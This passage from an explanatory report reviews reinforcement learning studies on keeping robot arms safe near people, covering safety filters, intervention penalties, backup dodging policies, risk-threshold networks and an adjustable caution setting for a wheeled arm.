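Penalties and budgets are more useful for harms that a filter can't check. *Reducing Safety Interventions in Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Thumm, Pelat and Althoff, 2023) includes a simulated task in which a robot has to press the correct button. The filter ignores wrong buttons, because a button can change from right to wrong while the robot is touching it, so stopping doesn't help. A learner with a harm budget pressed far fewer wrong buttons, while the filter prevented collisions. A designer can therefore use a filter for injuries and a budget for lesser faults.

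### Learning to avoid the filter

Each time the filter intervenes, the arm brakes hard and then has to start again. Stopping delays the reward for finishing, so training with the filter favors policies that trigger it less often. In a simulated task where an arm reached for targets near a person, Thumm and colleagues found that the filter intervened on up to 7.5% of steps early in training and 2.5% by the end.

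Penalising interventions could reduce them further, but the penalty was as difficult to choose as it was for the driving and simulated robot controllers in earlier sections. In the button task, a penalty of 0.01 points per intervention had no effect, while a penalty of 0.1 made the learner avoid the filter above all else and perform much worse.

Thumm and colleagues had more success with a second check that runs earlier. The filter normally verifies that the arm can stop after its next small step. The new check tests whether the arm can complete the policy's whole proposed action and then stop. If it can't, the program either tries random alternatives until one passes or moves the target to a nearby safe point.

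Both versions cut interventions to about 0.25% of steps. The random alternatives caused no loss of performance and the adjusted targets only a small one. Suppose each step lasts 0.2 seconds and each intervention loses a second. Over 400 steps, which is 80 seconds of movement, the ordinary filter would lose 10 seconds and the improved version only 1. (The study doesn't report these times.)

The early check reduces interventions partly by correcting the policy's proposals, so the reduction doesn't show that the policy itself became much better at avoiding people. A learner with a budget for interventions failed to combine good performance with few interventions on this task, even after extensive tuning.

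The researchers also ran their policies on a real arm near a person and reported smoother movements and fewer interventions, but they gave no measurements from that demonstration. Trials that measure how arms with learned controllers perform beside factory workers are hard to find. The 9% gain in the two factory cells came from changing the zones around existing arms, without changing their controllers.

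### Moving out of the way

Braking protects a worker from a moving arm, but the worker can still bump into it after it stops. *Safe Reinforcement Learning of Robot Trajectories in the Presence of Moving Obstacles* (Kiemel, Righetti and colleagues, 2024) describes a backup policy trained to move the arm out of the way instead. When the main policy proposes an action, a background simulation checks whether taking that action and then following the backup policy would lead to a collision. If it would, the arm follows the backup policy immediately.

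The researchers tested this in a simulation where the arm worked beside a person who reached for random points and ignored it. The main policy chose its actions at random, which made this a severe test of the backup.

| Backup | Average time to a collision | Actions replaced |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.4 s | – |
| Brake | 32 s | 7.1% |
| Dodge, looking 2 s ahead | 72 s | 4.5% |
| Dodge, with the person's movements predictable | Over 2,000 s | 4.3% |

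Compared with braking, dodging more than doubled the time between collisions and interfered less often. But the collisions include contact with a stationary arm, which Thumm and Althoff treat as safe, so the figures don't show that braking let the arm hit anyone.

The last two rows show how much depends on predicting the person's movements. A single simulation follows only one of the many they might make. Looking 3 seconds ahead instead of 2 didn't help when the person was unpredictable. The simulation was also too slow for a real arm, since looking 2 seconds ahead took almost five times as long as the movement itself.

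A risk network, which predicts the chance of a collision, is faster. Kiemel and colleagues trained a neural network to do this by running the backup policy many times from random starting points and recording which runs ended in a collision. The arm switches to the backup policy when the predicted risk exceeds a threshold. This check took less than a fifth of the available computing time. The network's predictions can be wrong, so the method reduces risk but does not guarantee safety.

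The threshold works much like a harm weight. The researchers trained policies to reach targets beside the simulated person, using two thresholds and two kinds of risk network. One kind estimates the risk of the proposed action directly, and the other estimates the risk of the situation that action is expected to lead to.

| Risk network | Threshold | Targets per second | Time to a collision | Targets per collision |
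|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judges the action | Looser | 0.79 | 96 s | 76 |
| Judges the action | Stricter | 0.49 | 191 s | 94 |
| Judges the next situation | Looser | 0.70 | 114 s | 80 |
| Judges the next situation | Stricter | 0.63 | 139 s | 88 |

In the first pair, the stricter threshold doubled the time between collisions but cut the work rate by 38%. Collisions per target reached, shown in the last column and calculated from the other two, fell by only 19%. Most of the apparent safety gain came from doing less work, so a factory that ran the arm for longer to make up its output would lose much of the benefit.

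The result was better in a test where the obstacles followed fixed orbits. With the network that evaluates the next situation, a stricter threshold cut the work rate by 4% and collisions per target by 44%. Again, caution reduces performance less when the controller can predict what will happen.

None of these policies is ready to work beside people. They averaged one collision every 96 to 191 seconds, or 19 to 38 an hour, and the study doesn't measure how hard the collisions were. The arm collided far less often with the same simulated person when its task was to drop balls into moving hoops. It scored 1.19 times a second and averaged more than 20,000 seconds between collisions, probably because the task left it more freedom to stay away from the person's hands. Kiemel and colleagues also ran a policy on a real arm in the fixed-orbit test, but no person was involved.

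### An arm on wheels with adjustable caution

A factory may want an arm to be more cautious at some times than at others. Groom, Wilson and colleagues (2026), in *Risk-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Mobile Manipulation*, trained a simulated arm on a wheeled base with a caution setting that an operator can change while the robot is running. The setting ranges from −1 (risk-seeking) to 1 (risk-averse).

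During training, a distributional critic predicts the range of possible returns, and the setting changes how much weight each part of the range receives. The worst fifth of outcomes gets 20% of the weight at a setting of 0, about 56% at 1, and about 3% at −1. Unlike CVaR, this method always gives good outcomes some weight. Groom and colleagues also tried CVaR, but couldn't train it to pick up objects, and it performed very badly in a navigation test when α was below 0.05.

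The first policy learned with exact information about its surroundings, which a real robot wouldn't have. A second policy then learned to copy the first using images from a simulated depth camera, with the caution setting as one of its inputs.

Groom and colleagues tested the second policy 800 times at each setting on a difficult task, picking up a cube near the limit of the arm's reach. Cautious settings gave better average returns in the worst fifth of attempts. Risk-seeking settings gave higher returns overall because the arm tried to grasp the cube sooner and had more time to hold it in place. However, some of these hurried grasps were poor. The benefits faded at the extremes of −1 and 1. The researchers report success and collision rates only in graphs and describe overall performance as comparable to that of policies without a caution setting.

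The caution setting also can't make up for a reward that gives collisions too little weight. Under the published weights for the navigation task, reaching the target earns 150 points and a collision loses 5. If we ignore the smaller terms, a policy that maximises its average return would attempt the task rather than stay put even with a 96% chance of crashing. At the most cautious setting, 1, it would still do so with a chance of nearly 80%, though an operator who chose that setting might expect far more protection.

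All of these tests took place in simulation, and the moving obstacle was a cylinder, not a person. A real version would also need safety rules beyond those for a fixed arm. According to ISO's (2025) summary, ISO 10218-2 doesn't cover hazards from the movement of a mobile base. The base also affects the separation distance, because the arm's speed towards a worker includes the speed of the base, and the arm doesn't fully stop until the wheels do.
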